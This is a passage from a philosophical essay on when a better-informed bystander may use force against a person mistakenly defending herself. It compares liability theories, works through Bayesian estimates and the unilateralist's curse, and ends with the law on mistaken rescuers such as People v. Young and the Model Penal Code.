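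We can test this by supposing that the driver has been thrown clear and the empty car is still rolling towards the child. The bystander can stop it only by pushing the driver under its wheels. She is as responsible as before, and it would be just as unfair for the child to die in her place. Yet few people would allow the bystander to do this. Bazargan could say, as many philosophers accept, that using someone as a means is worse than killing her to stop a threat she herself poses. Even so, the case suggests that comparative fairness does not by itself justify a very large discount. There are independent reasons for *some* discount, but the only reason to set it at 80 per cent seems to be that a smaller one would not let the bystander kill the resident.

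### More victims, and a victim who took a risk

Bazargan's account gives a different result when more lives are at stake. A woman is paid to transport volatile materials by motorway. She takes every reasonable precaution, but an explosion is about to kill twenty people. If she is 5 per cent responsible, she is liable to as much harm as someone fully responsible for one death, because 5 per cent of twenty is one. Bazargan concludes that she is liable to be killed, and finds this wholly plausible.

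If full culpability also multiplies liability by ten, two victims would be enough to make the agent liable to be killed, because five per cent of two deaths is a tenth of a death, and ten times that is one death. A careful driver would then be liable to be killed if her car veered towards two children, but not if it veered towards one, which is a surprisingly sharp difference. This matters less to the bystander in the transporter's case. Killing her to save twenty people meets even the tenfold requirement, so he may do it whether or not she is liable.

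The result also changes if the victim has been reckless. Suppose the visitor knows that she looks exactly like the killer but still knocks on a stranger's door late at night. She is then partly responsible for the danger. If the resident is only slightly more responsible, letting the visitor die involves little comparative unfairness, so Bazargan's discount is too small to justify killing the resident. A third party who can save the visitor only by killing the resident must let her die, even though her death would be slightly worse than the resident's.

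This seems more plausible than McMahan's view that a slight difference in responsibility can be decisive. But it also requires the bystander to know something about the visitor. The twin in the standard case has no idea that he resembles a killer, so he has not been reckless, although van der Vossen would say that he is liable to the resident anyway. A bystander who knows only that the man at the door is not the killer cannot tell whether the man has been reckless.

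Bazargan uses similar reasoning about a paramedic whose ambulance goes out of control on the way to a patient. The patient turns out to have only heartburn, so killing the paramedic would not also cause the patient's death. Bazargan still thinks a third party may not kill the paramedic to save the child in her path, because everyone benefits from ambulances and we have hypothetically agreed to accept their risks. Unlike Quong, he does not extend this argument to ordinary drivers, partly because public transport could take people to the cinema with less risk.

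### What the bystander may do to each agent

The bystander may do some harm even to an agent who is not liable. If saving a life justifies harm up to 10 per cent as bad as death, he may break the phone user's wrist to stop her from answering, since Bazargan counts a broken wrist as about 5 per cent as bad as death. He may do no more than restrain her if restraint would be enough, or if the harm she threatens is too small to justify an injury.

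The table gives the most harm the bystander may do to the agent to save one innocent victim who has not been reckless, when nothing gentler would work. The entries on compensation are based on the common view that people harmed as the lesser evil are owed compensation. If the agent dies, it would go to her estate.

| Account | Mistaken resident | Conscientious driver | Phone user | Is compensation owed? |
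|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Kill; she is liable | Kill; she is liable | Injure, but not kill | Yes; McMahan accepts that even a liable agent can be owed it for more than her fair share of the harm |
| Ferzan | Injure, but not kill | Injure, but not kill | Injure, but not kill | Yes, to all three |
| Quong | Kill; she is liable | Injure, but not kill | Injure, but not kill | Not to the resident, but to the other two |
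| Bazargan | Kill, as the lesser evil | Kill, as the lesser evil | Injure, but not kill | Yes, for harm beyond what each is liable to |

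## Deciding whether the agent may resist the bystander

If the bystander uses force, the resident will probably fight back. She has just opened her door to someone who looks like a murderer, and now a stranger is aiming a rifle at her. The natural explanation is that the stranger is the killer's accomplice. On her evidence, she may shoot the stranger for the same reason that she may shoot the caller. Even a gentle intervention can look deadly to her. A man who grabs the barrel of her gun will at worst bruise her, but as far as she can tell, he is disarming her in front of someone who is about to kill her.

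The bystander knows that the caller is harmless, and on some accounts of liability the bystander may kill the resident to save the caller. If what people may do depends on their own evidence, the resident and the bystander may each shoot the other. Some philosophers think this is impossible, some find it tragic, and others see nothing odd in it.

The bystander and the agent can each be permitted to fight the other without logical contradiction. "She may shoot him" contradicts "She may not shoot him", but not "He may shoot her." Even Moore and Hurd (2020), who deny in *Moral Combat* that two people can be right to fight each other, accept that one person's duty to do something does not strictly contradict that same person's duty not to do it. They object to such conflicts because they think them unfair.

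### Hurd's correspondence thesis

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd had already defended this position in *Moral Combat* (1999). Under her correspondence thesis, whether an act is justified determines whether others are justified in permitting or preventing it. So if the resident is justified in shooting, the bystander cannot be justified in stopping her.

Moore and Hurd use a shipwreck to illustrate what the thesis rules out. Two mothers reach a plank that can keep only one infant afloat. Each might seem to have a duty to put her own child on the plank, to throw the other child off, and to resist the other mother when she tries to do the same. Moore and Hurd call this *strong* moral combat, because each has a duty to defeat the other. In *weak* moral combat each is only permitted to do so, and in *mixed* cases one has a duty and the other a permission. The combat is weak if the resident and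 the bystander may both shoot, and mixed if the resident's child is at home and she is required to shoot on her evidence.

Moore and Hurd begin with a single person who has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. She would fail morally whatever she did, however good her intentions, and they think that would be wildly unfair. They think moral combat is unfair to people collectively in the same way, turning them into "moral gladiators", because both mothers can fail in their duties but at most one can succeed. Consequentialists can also argue that a good outcome is good whoever brings it about, so it cannot be right for one person to produce it and right for another to prevent it. Moore and Hurd cannot rely on this argument because they accept constraints, so they have only the appeal to fairness.

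Blameless mistakes look like counterexamples to the thesis. *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* (Hurd 1999) discusses a case from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt. A woman sees a man circling her house and reasonably believes he has come to kill her, but he is only there to read the meter. Greenawalt thinks she is justified in shooting at him and he is justified in shooting back. Hurd replies that the woman does wrong but is not culpable, like someone who walks off with another person's umbrella thinking it is his own. Hurd wants the law to excuse the woman instead of treating her as justified.

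On this view, the resident does wrong by shooting at the twin. If the facts justify the bystander in killing her, she also does wrong by shooting at the bystander. She is not to blame for either wrong. There is no moral combat, because only the bystander acts rightly.

Hurd also argues that Greenawalt's standard is circular. If an act is justified whenever the agent reasonably believes it is justified, we still don't know what she has to believe. Evidence must also be evidence *of* something, so there must be some truth about when killing is wrong. This is a good objection to Greenawalt's formula as Hurd states it, but not to Parfit's evidence-relative sense of "wrong", which includes a standard based on the facts.

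The argument from fairness is harder to assess. Hurd's own view may also seem unfair, since it implies that the resident does wrong although she is conscientious and reasonable. Hurd could answer that the resident could have done the right thing by lowering her gun, whereas one of the mothers had to fail. But perspectivists hold that the resident and the bystander both act permissibly, so neither fails morally, even if only one of them succeeds. Moore and Hurd deny that there are duties merely to try, so for them a mother who tries and is defeated has failed in her duty. A perspectivist can disagree and say that the fight is a terrible misfortune in which nobody does wrong.

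### Roles, desserts and gladiators

Roles also pose a problem for the correspondence thesis. Many people think that citizens may be morally required to disobey an unjust law while judges may be morally required to punish them for it. In *Justifiably Punishing the Justified*, Hurd (1992) presents a dilemma between accepting that courts will punish people who acted justifiably and giving up some of the values behind the separation of powers and judging by rules. In her book, she denies that roles could create such a conflict and argues that the law cannot require people to do what morality forbids.

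In a similar case from Greenawalt, an inmate escapes from prison because he has good reason to fear serious injury, and he means to surrender once he is safe. The guards seem justified in stopping him. Hurd points out that if they are justified only because they cannot tell what he intends, a guard who did know would be wrong to stop him. The case would then be like that of the meter-reader. If guards ought to stop every escape, including his, the role itself would produce moral combat. But roles probably make little difference in the doorway case. If the bystander were the twin's bodyguard, he might have a duty to save the twin that a stranger lacks, but it is hard to believe that being hired would let him kill someone whom a stranger may not kill.

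Competition is a more ordinary kind of conflict. When two people approach a buffet with one dessert left, each may take it, and whoever takes it first prevents the other from doing so. Hurd does not count this as moral combat because both have only what Jeremy Bentham called "naked" liberties. Neither has a duty to take the dessert, to leave it, or to let the other have it. The thesis covers only stronger permissions, where the person has a duty to do the act or others have a duty not to interfere. Moore and Hurd add that killing people cannot be like choosing a dessert, because killing always matters morally.

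Gladiators are a harder case for Moore and Hurd, who think that people forced to fight in an arena are not permitted to kill each other, although we might excuse them if they do. McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, considers two prisoners whose guards will kill them both unless they fight to the death. They have no chance to toss a coin first. McMahan thinks each has a lesser-evil justification for trying to kill the other, because it is better for one to survive than for both to die. Moore and Hurd could say that this too is only excusable, but it seems odd to say both men must refuse to fight when refusing would save nobody.

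If McMahan is right about the prisoners, the correspondence thesis is false, because two people who know all the facts can be justified in trying to kill each other. McMahan thinks such cases are rare, so the thesis may still hold most of the time. The doorway case is not an exception, because if the resident and the bystander both knew the facts, neither would have any reason to shoot.

### A permission is not a right against interference

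The dessert case shows that a person can have a bare permission to do something without having a right against interference. This means that she does no wrong by doing it, but others have no duty to let her.

According to perspectivism, the resident's evidence permits her to shoot. But she has no right against the bystander's interference, because that would require him to have a duty not to interfere, and his evidence gives him no such duty. Her permission is therefore bare with respect to him. An objectivist would deny that she is permitted to shoot at all.

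The resident still has other rights. Moore and Hurd mention H. L. A. Hart's idea that general duties form a "perimeter" that indirectly protects bare permissions. For example, I may race you to the dessert, but I may not break your arm to get there first. Likewise, the bystander may not hurt the resident more than he needs to. Her right over her own body restricts him, and she would have that right whether or not she was permitted to shoot. If he may kill her, that is because she has lost that right or he may override it, and her permission to shoot does not determine whether either is true.

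The bystander's permission may also be bare. On van der Vossen's view, the resident is liable to the bystander, as she is to the twin. The bystander is also liable to her, because she justifiably believes that he is helping a murderer, so neither would wrong the other by shooting. This view avoids the contradiction, but it gives neither of them grounds to complain about the other, which seems implausible when one of them is mistaken.

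Alexander does call the case tragic in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*. He describes the resident as an "innocent aggressor", someone who threatens another person without justification but also without culpability. The twin might become one too if he fights back. Alexander thinks a third party who knew all the facts would have no more reason to help the twin than to help the resident, unless some moral tie-breaker applied. Third parties may harm innocent aggressors only as the lesser evil, and killing one person to save another is not the lesser evil. By this reasoning, an informed bystander has no justification for trying to kill the resident, and she may resist him.

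Her mistake seems a good tie-breaker, since nobody would be in danger without it. Alexander would disagree, because he rejects McMahan's claim that an innocent driver is liable for having chosen to take a risk. He argues that risks are reciprocal, since a pedestrian who carries a device for blowing up cars that veer towards him also imposes a risk on careful drivers. But the twin carries no such device and only wants to use the telephone.

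### McMahan's bombers and Steinhoff's reply

In the doorway case, it is hard to separate the resident's ignorance from the question of whether people may resist a justified attack. McMahan separates them with a case in which everyone knows all the relevant facts. A bomber crew of five is fighting in a just war. Bombing a military target will save a hundred civilians from being killed, and nothing else will. But the explosion will throw debris across the border of a neutral country and kill five villagers there. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun and can shoot the bombers down first.

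McMahan assumes that the bombing is justified as the lesser evil. The villagers keep their right not to be killed, and the bombers infringe it. Most people he has asked think that the villagers may shoot the plane down, and he once defended that view himself. He now thinks they probably may not, because none of the possible justifications works:

- Shooting down the plane is not the lesser evil. It would kill five people to save five, and a hundred more would die.
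- The bombers are not liable. If they were, neutral outsiders could also kill them, and the bombers would have no right to defend themselves. Even the enemy soldiers whose wrongdoing made the raid necessary might be allowed to kill them. McMahan finds this implausible, and concludes that people whose acts the facts justify are not liable to defensive harm.
- A special permission to favour one's own life would allow too much. Someone fleeing a murderer across a wobbly bridge could shake off an innocent person who was sitting on it.

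The villagers may be permitted to resist in a way that doesn't hurt the crew. McMahan thinks that if they had a remote control that could jam the bomb doors, they would be permitted to use it, even though the hundred civilians would then die. He thinks preventing a rescue is not as bad as killing. A neutral outsider would not be permitted to jam the doors, and might even be permitted to stop the villagers from doing so, though not by killing the villagers. So the villagers seem to have a bare permission to jam the doors, without a right against interference.

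McMahan accepts that the villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right to life. Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, replies that they have done nothing to forfeit their right to defend it either. If the villagers have a right that nobody interfere with their self-defence, the bombers cannot also have a right to defend themselves against the villagers. Steinhoff allows that the bombers may shoot back, but only because their mission is so important. He also sees a moral difference between the two groups, because the villagers threatened nobody until the bombers threatened them.

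Steinhoff imagines five hundred other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, defending the original five. On McMahan's account, the villagers would all be threatening people who are not liable, so they would be liable to be killed. The bombers could then kill more than five hundred people, none of whom had threatened anyone before the raid, to save a hundred. Steinhoff finds this unacceptable, and it seems a serious problem for McMahan.

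He also answers the worry about outsiders by separating liability from permission. Suppose Karl is about to slap me out of spite, and his father, a dictator, will kill a hundred innocent people if I defend myself. Karl is liable to defensive force, but I ought not to use it. Similarly, a neutral outsider may have no justification for shooting down the bombers even if the bombers are liable to defensive force.

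McMahan's other main argument concerns a passerby who breaks into a house to get insulin for a stranger in a diabetic coma. The owner may not harm her to stop her, and McMahan thinks this is because she is justified. In Steinhoff's version, the house contains two doses, and the passerby spitefully takes the more expensive one although the cheaper one would work just as well. Her act is no longer justified, but if stopping her would leave no time to save the diabetic, the owner must still let her go. She therefore seems to be protected because the diabetic's life is at stake, not because she is justified.

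Steinhoff argues persuasively that the bombers' justification does not by itself make them immune from attack, but he has not shown that the villagers may shoot, all things considered. His own example of Karl shows that self-defence can be wrong when it would lead to the deaths of a hundred people. Karl, however, faces only a slap, which is much easier to put up with than being killed.

McMahan and Steinhoff's disagreement matters to the resident only if the bystander is overriding a right she still has, as Bazargan believes. If she is liable to be killed, the bystander infringes no right of hers, and both would deny that she has a right to resist. Even if Bazargan is right, Steinhoff's defence of the villagers does not fit her well, because they were living quietly and she was about to kill someone. The twin, who has threatened nobody, is more like the villagers.

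### When the facts justify the act and when only the evidence does

McMahan's bombers have a *fact-relative* justification, which nothing they could learn would undermine. The resident's justification is *merely evidence-relative* and would disappear if she found out who the caller was. McMahan also distinguishes being justified from being permitted, because a justified act must not only avoid being wrong but also be supported by a positive moral reason.

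Two people can easily both be permitted to attack each other in the evidence-relative sense, since each needs only good evidence that the other is threatening unjustified harm. Both are much more rarely justified in the fact-relative sense, though the gladiators perhaps are. According to McMahan, a fact-relative justification protects a person from being liable to defensive harm, but a merely evidence-relative one does not, which is why he can hold the conscientious driver liable.

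So if the caller is the twin and the facts justify killing the resident, McMahan's view protects the bystander and not the resident. If the caller is the killer, the resident is defending herself against a murderer, and the bystander is mistaken, however good his evidence. He has no right to stop her and may himself be liable to defensive force.

A bystander who is right about the caller may still lack a fact-relative justification for shooting the resident. If her gun is empty and neither she nor the bystander knows it, only his evidence would justify his shot, and she would keep her right not to be shot. So even though he knows more than she does, he would lack the kind of justification that would make it wrong, on the facts, for her to resist.

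### Before and after a warning

If the bystander speaks, this can change what the resident may do. Suppose the caller is the twin, her gun is loaded, and only killing her will save him.

At first she knows nothing about the twin and sees only a second attacker. Then the bystander, a stranger, shouts that the caller is the killer's brother. She has good reason to doubt this, but it is now slightly more likely that both men are harmless. If she can get behind the door without putting herself in more danger, a perspectivist should say she ought to do that instead of shooting. If she can't, she may still fight back. Finally, her own brother confirms what the stranger said, and she has good reason to believe him.

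The table shows what each view implies about using lethal force against the bystander at each point. The entries for Hurd, McMahan and Steinhoff assume that the facts justify killing her because she is liable.

| View | Before any warning | After a warning she has reason to doubt | After a warning she has reason to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurd | Wrong but blameless | Wrong but blameless | Wrong and culpable |
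| McMahan | Permissible on her evidence, but he is not liable | Permissible on her evidence, but he is not liable | Impermissible on her evidence too |
| Steinhoff | No right to resist | No right to resist | No right to resist |
| Van der Vossen | Permissible; he is liable to her | Permissible while she justifiably suspects him | Impermissible; he is not liable to her |
| Perspectivism with bare permissions | Permissible, but he may stop her | Permissible if she has no safer option | Impermissible |
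| Alexander | Permissible, unless a tie-breaker favours the twin | Permissible, unless a tie-breaker favours the twin | Depends on whether she believes it |

Alexander's last entry differs because he thinks culpability depends on what people believe, however poor their reasons. He still counts the resident as innocent if she stubbornly refuses to believe her brother. Hurd does not, because she thinks people are culpable if they fail to draw the right conclusion from their evidence.

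If the resident believes her brother and lowers the gun, the twin is safe and the bystander no longer needs to use force. If the bystander fires anyway, he is attacking someone who threatens nobody, and she may defend herself against him.

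## Testing a bystander's claim to know more

A real bystander would not know for certain who was at the door. He would have some evidence, such as a scar he remembers, and would have to decide how far to trust it.

Van der Vossen's theory allows better-informed third parties to step in. He thinks it will tend to protect people's rights in practice if people are fairly good at judging who is liable. That depends on what makes one person's evidence better than another's, and on how often people who think they know more are right.

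### Three ways of seeming to know more

Suppose the bystander went to school with both brothers. The caller has a scar on his chin, and the bystander remembers the harmless brother having one. Whether this puts the bystander in a better position than the resident depends on what else each of them knows.

- He may have all her evidence and more. He has heard the police warning, he can see the caller as well as she can, and he has also recognised the scar.
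- Each may have evidence that the other lacks. He has seen the scar but has not heard the warning, or she can see the caller reaching into his coat and he can't.
- He may only feel sure. The caller has a kind face, or the resident strikes him as someone who panics.

Only the first position gives him a clear reason to prefer his own judgement. If he reasons as well as she does and has already considered everything she knows, her opinion adds nothing new. His extra evidence could mislead him, since the killer might have a scar too, but it is more likely to help. In the second position, neither can claim to know more overall until they have combined their evidence. In the third, he has a feeling, which deserves only as much trust as his record of being right about such things supports.

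A bystander may not be able to tell whether he knows more than the person acting, because he can't see what she knows. If her fear makes no sense to him, she may be panicking, or she may have heard something he hasn't.

### From a scar to a probability

Bayes' rule describes how much evidence should change a probability. The easiest way to apply it is to write the probability as odds and multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

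1. The police warning leaves a 1 per cent chance that the caller is the harmless twin. The odds are 1 to 99.
2. The scar is 200 times likelier on the twin than on the killer. The odds become 200 to 99, or about 67 per cent.
3. The caller knocks with his left hand, as the twin always did. This is 20 times likelier if he is the twin, and is independent of the scar. The odds become 4,000 to 99, or about 98 per cent.

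The probability that the caller is the twin depends on how likely each brother was to turn up, as well as on the scar. If they had been equally likely, the scar's "200 times likelier" would make the probability 99.5 per cent. A bystander who has not heard the warning might reasonably start from even odds. Because he knew less, he would then be much surer that the caller was the twin than a bystander who had heard it.

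Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, finds a similar mistake in arguments that crime statistics can justify pre-emptive force. Men committed nearly 80 per cent of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But even if a different person had committed each recorded violent crime, only about 0.6 per cent of American men would have committed one that year. So the fact that a stranger is a man is very little evidence that he is dangerous.

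Bolinger also warns against counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a fleet consists of nine minivans and a motorcycle, and 90 per cent of its vehicles are very safe. Someone who sees that she has picked the motorcycle should not think it safer than other motorcycles just because it belongs to a safe fleet. The bystander could make the same mistake with his second sign. If the scar came from a fall that also ruined the boy's right hand, whichever brother has the scar will knock with his left. The knock then adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 67 per cent.

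The starting figure of 1 per cent is also open to question, because it depends on which group we compare the caller with. He is one of the men who fit the description, but also one of the men who knock and wait. Bolinger points out that anyone belongs to countless groups, including artificial ones such as "99 murderous assassins and you", and that we need a reason to treat one of them as relevant. Both signs together would raise a starting chance of 0.1 per cent to only 80 per cent, but would raise one of 10 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

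The same calculation can include a hunch. If the bystander gets a good feeling about 80 per cent of harmless people and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, a good feeling about the caller is four times as likely if he is the twin. It raises the probability that he is the twin from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

### What each figure could support

Whether a probability is high enough to justify a given means depends on what happens if the bystander is wrong. Assume that the resident's shot would kill the caller, and that the killer would kill the resident if she were disarmed. The second assumption may be too pessimistic because, as Bolinger remarks, even a ruthless hitman spends most of his time not attacking anyone.

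| The bystander's evidence | Chance that the caller is the twin | What the bystander could do |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | 1% | Look more closely; ask the caller who he is |
| The warning and the scar | 67% | Tell the resident what he has seen; knock the gun aside if he can protect her afterwards |
| The warning, the scar and the knock | 98% | Knock the gun aside; injure her if nothing gentler would work; kill her only on some accounts |

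If the chance that the caller is harmless is 1 per cent, knocking the gun aside would almost certainly leave her unarmed in front of a murderer. If it is 67 per cent, knocking the gun aside would expose her to a 33 per cent risk of death and spare the caller a 67 per cent risk. That is worth doing if both deaths count equally, but taking away someone's only defence seems worse than failing to save a stranger. If her death counts twice as heavily for that reason, the bystander has to be more than two-thirds sure that the caller is harmless, and the scar alone makes him only slightly surer than that. If it counts ten times as heavily, he has to be about 91 per cent sure.

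He can lower this figure by staying to help. Suppose he keeps his rifle aimed at the caller, so that the killer would have only a one in ten chance of killing her. He may then knock the gun aside if he is slightly more than 50 per cent sure, even with the tenfold weight.

Speaking is also risky, because a shout that makes her hesitate could get her killed. At 67 per cent, he should tell her about the scar and the brother rather than announce that the caller is harmless. She can then weigh the scar against what she already knows.

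Killing her is different because she dies whether or not he is right. On Ferzan's account, or Alexander's, killing her to save one person would be wrong even if he were certain. Accounts that make her liable do so only if the caller is the twin.

Bazargan's figures give a rough idea of how sure the bystander would have to be. Suppose killing someone who is not liable must avert ten times as much harm as it causes. If the resident's death counted for nothing whenever she was liable, the bystander would have to be about 91 per cent sure. On Bazargan's account, with a discount of exactly 80 per cent, killing her is barely permissible even when the bystander is certain, so any doubt rules it out. With a 90 per cent discount, he would have to be about 95 per cent sure, and the two signs would be enough. The killer might also go on to kill other people, which would raise all these figures.

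Nobody has established how confident a defender must be, and Alexander complains that almost every theorist of self-defence has ignored the question. He imagines a third party who sees two armed women approaching a victim. They are equally likely to be two murderers or two innocent people whom somebody has deceived. If any chance of innocence protected them, nobody could ever treat an attacker as culpable, since there is always some chance. Alexander thinks the required confidence must be above 50 per cent, but does not know how far above. He returned to the question in *The Need to Attend to Probabilities* (2018). The standards courts apply to mistaken rescuers do not settle the moral question.

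One of Bolinger's cases suggests that, for killing, the threshold is well above 50 per cent. A villain locks Defender in a room with Alan. If both are alive in five minutes, the villain will toss a coin and kill Defender if it lands heads. Bolinger thinks that Defender may not kill Alan to escape this risk, even if she is 60 per cent confident that Alan arranged it. The bystander seems to have a weaker case than Defender, because only Defender is protecting her own life.

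### Ninety guilty people in a hundred

These calculations all rely on expected value, but van der Vossen argues that acting well under uncertainty can't depend on expected value alone. Suppose Annie knows there is a 90 per cent chance that Vince is liable to be killed, and that this is enough to justify killing him. If saving his victims has a net value of V, killing him has an expected value of 0.9V. Now suppose she faces a hundred people, and knows that ninety are about to kill five innocent people and that the other ten are innocent. Killing one of the hundred at random also has an expected value of 0.9V, but van der Vossen thinks she clearly may not do it.

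If he is right, a bystander who is 98 per cent sure because of the scar and the knock may be in a better position than one who is 98 per cent sure for a purely statistical reason. The second bystander might know only that the caller came out of a hall where 98 of the 100 men were harmless.

There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The expected values are equal only if each guilty person in the crowd threatens five victims of his own. If the ninety are acting together, killing one of them probably saves nobody, which is enough to explain why it is wrong. The risk to the innocent also differs, since each innocent person in the crowd has a 1 per cent chance of being shot, whereas Vince will certainly be shot if he is innocent.

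A more general objection is that people may be wrong to distrust statistics. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, describes the best-known example, which comes from a real lawsuit. A bus damages Smith's car, and the only evidence that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company is that the company runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. Most people would not hold the company liable on that evidence, but they would on the word of an eyewitness who is 80 per cent reliable. Adams thinks they are right, because a court that relied on bare statistics would violate the defendant's right to security. This is roughly the right that anyone who puts your interests at risk be reliably disposed not to harm you wrongfully.

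Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Bolinger suggests in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that the difference between the two kinds of evidence may come from what is at stake if we are wrong, rather than from a deep defect in statistics. DNA evidence is also awkward for those who distrust statistics, because it is explicitly statistical and courts generally accept cases based on it alone.

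Another response is to keep expected value but change what goes into it. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar points out that the "utilities" in decision theory only measure how strongly our reasons support an outcome. They can therefore reflect how someone dies as well as how many people die. Someone who thinks killing a person picked at random is especially bad can give that outcome a lower utility, so the two cases no longer have the same expected value. This saves the method, but we have to know how bad such a killing is before we can calculate expected value. Lazar also rejects the usual argument for maximising expected value, that it produces the best results in the long run. People who accept constraints do not think good long-run results justify killing someone now.

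Van der Vossen's comparison gives some support to the idea that the source of the bystander's evidence matters as well as its strength. But this makes little difference to a bystander who has recognised the scar, because the scar is evidence about this particular caller. It matters more to a bystander who reasons only that most people who knock on doors are harmless.

### When ten people are watching

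Suppose the caller really is the killer and ten neighbours are watching. Each independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking him for the harmless brother. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. So there is about a 40 per cent chance that someone wrongly intervenes, even though each neighbour is 95 per cent reliable.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the value of acting, even if none of them is biased. If each of N people has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same problem arises when any one member of a group can *spoil* something, as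 a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The bystander is in this position because he can spoil the resident's shot.

The 40 per cent figure depends on the neighbours' mistakes being independent. If the same scar would mislead them all, the chance of a wrongful intervention is only about 5 per cent, but their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. The 5 per cent error rate is invented. Anyone relying on ten human overseers to stop an AI system would need to know their actual error rates.

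Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each person can allow for the curse by asking what the action is probably worth if hers is the most favourable estimate in the group. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if her estimate of the value is above zero. With two people, it should be above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above one standard deviation.
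- People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or as the paper puts it, "comply in action, defy in thought". They could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think that a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though hardly anyone would accept it.

The neighbours have no time to vote, but the bystander can notice what the others do. Suppose each neighbour would recognise the twin and raise the alarm half the time, but would mistake the killer for the twin 5% of the time. If only one neighbour was watching, an alarm would be ten times likelier if the caller was the twin. If ten were watching and only one raised the alarm, the silence of the other nine would outweigh it, and that result would be about 32 times likelier if the caller was the killer.

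Waiting for a second neighbour to raise the alarm independently would also help. With the same figures, this would reduce the chance of a wrongful intervention from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the caller was the twin, there would still be a 99 per cent chance that at least two people recognised him.

The neighbours' silence is evidence only if they could have recognised the twin. If none of them knew the brothers, the old schoolmate has all their evidence and more, and has no reason to defer to them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar worry about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include outsiders, and that people may remember the successes of acting alone better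 than the failures. They also grant that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm, because other pressures held people back. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites this concession as a reason to doubt the principle.

### When informed people still disagree

Sharing evidence should bring people closer to agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree if their conclusions and rationality are common knowledge between them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that real people rarely meet these conditions, because they start with different assumptions and often can't be sure that others are reporting their opinions honestly. The resident can't check whether the stranger across the street is honest, and the stranger can't tell whether she is calm enough to judge his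 evidence fairly.

One view is that when two equally capable people have the same evidence and still disagree, each should move towards the other's opinion. Another is that whoever reasoned better may keep their opinion. The second view is little help to a bystander in a hurry, because both people will usually think they reasoned better.

When people have different evidence, averaging their estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose two neighbours have both heard the police warning. One has seen only the scar, and correctly puts the chance that the caller is the twin at 67 per cent. The other has noticed only the left-handed knock, and correctly puts it at 17 per cent. The average is 42 per cent, but if each tells the other what he noticed, both should conclude that the chance is 98 per cent. So neighbours who have time for only a few words should say what they have noticed rather than how sure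 they are.

### Checks before stepping in

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often catch individuals' mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to detect the dangers. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, which may lack such safeguards.

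By the same reasoning, the bystander should prefer a means that leaves time to correct a mistake over killing the resident, which he can't undo. If he takes the gun and keeps the caller at a distance, he can still listen to the resident and give the gun back if she is right. If she was mistaken, he should follow Alexander's advice about innocent attackers, explain the mistake and let her go.

Waiting for better evidence can also cost a life. Page (2023), in *Defensive Killing by Police*, notes that a defender who waits to see what is in someone's hands is more likely to be killed, and a bystander who waits too long loses the chance to save the twin. But if there is time, even a few seconds, he should ask himself:

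- Does he know why the resident thinks the caller is dangerous?
- Would he expect to see the same signs if the caller were the killer?
- Are his signs independent, or do they have a common source?
- Could other people who are doing nothing have seen what he has seen?
- If he is wrong, who will be hurt, and can he still prevent it?
- Is there a means he could reverse that has a good enough chance of working?

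## How the law judges rescuers who were mistaken

A bystander can make all these checks and still hurt someone who was doing nothing unlawful. Common-law courts have given two main answers to whether he has then committed a crime. Under the older rule, often called the alter ego rule, a rescuer may use force only if the person he defends could lawfully have used it, whatever the rescuer believed. Under the newer rule, courts judge the rescuer by what he believed, though most American states also require that he had good reason to believe it.

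### The passer-by on 54th Street

The New York Court of Appeals applied the older rule in *People v. Young* (1962). Two plainclothes detectives were arresting a man who had argued with a motorist in midtown Manhattan and refused to leave the roadway. The man resisted, and Gerald Young came out of the crowd and punched one detective in the head, then fell on the other and injured his kneecap. Young testified that he had seen two middle-aged white men pulling at a crying black youth and nearly dragging his trousers off. He did not know any of them and did not ask anyone what was going on.

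The trial court convicted Young of assault. An intermediate court reversed the conviction because it thought he had made a reasonable mistake, but the Court of Appeals restored it by five votes to two. The majority held that a person's right to defend someone else should ordinarily be no greater than that other person's right to defend himself. McGriff had no right to resist a lawful arrest, so Young had no right to help him. The prosecution had to show only that Young meant to strike the blow.

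Judge Froessel, dissenting, pointed out that in New York someone who killed to protect another person already had a defence if he reasonably but mistakenly believed that the person he killed was about to inflict great injury. It seemed perverse to deny the same defence to someone who had only thrown a punch. Froessel wanted to send the case back rather than acquit Young, so that the lower court could decide whether Young's mistake was reasonable, which it had assumed without looking into the facts.

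### Rules based on what the rescuer believed

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state legislatures, takes the other approach. Section 3.05, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, sets three conditions for using force to protect someone else:

- The rescuer would be justified in using the same force to protect himself from the injury he believes the other person faces.
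- If the facts were as the rescuer believes, the other person would be justified in using that force.
- The rescuer believes that he has to intervene to protect the other person.

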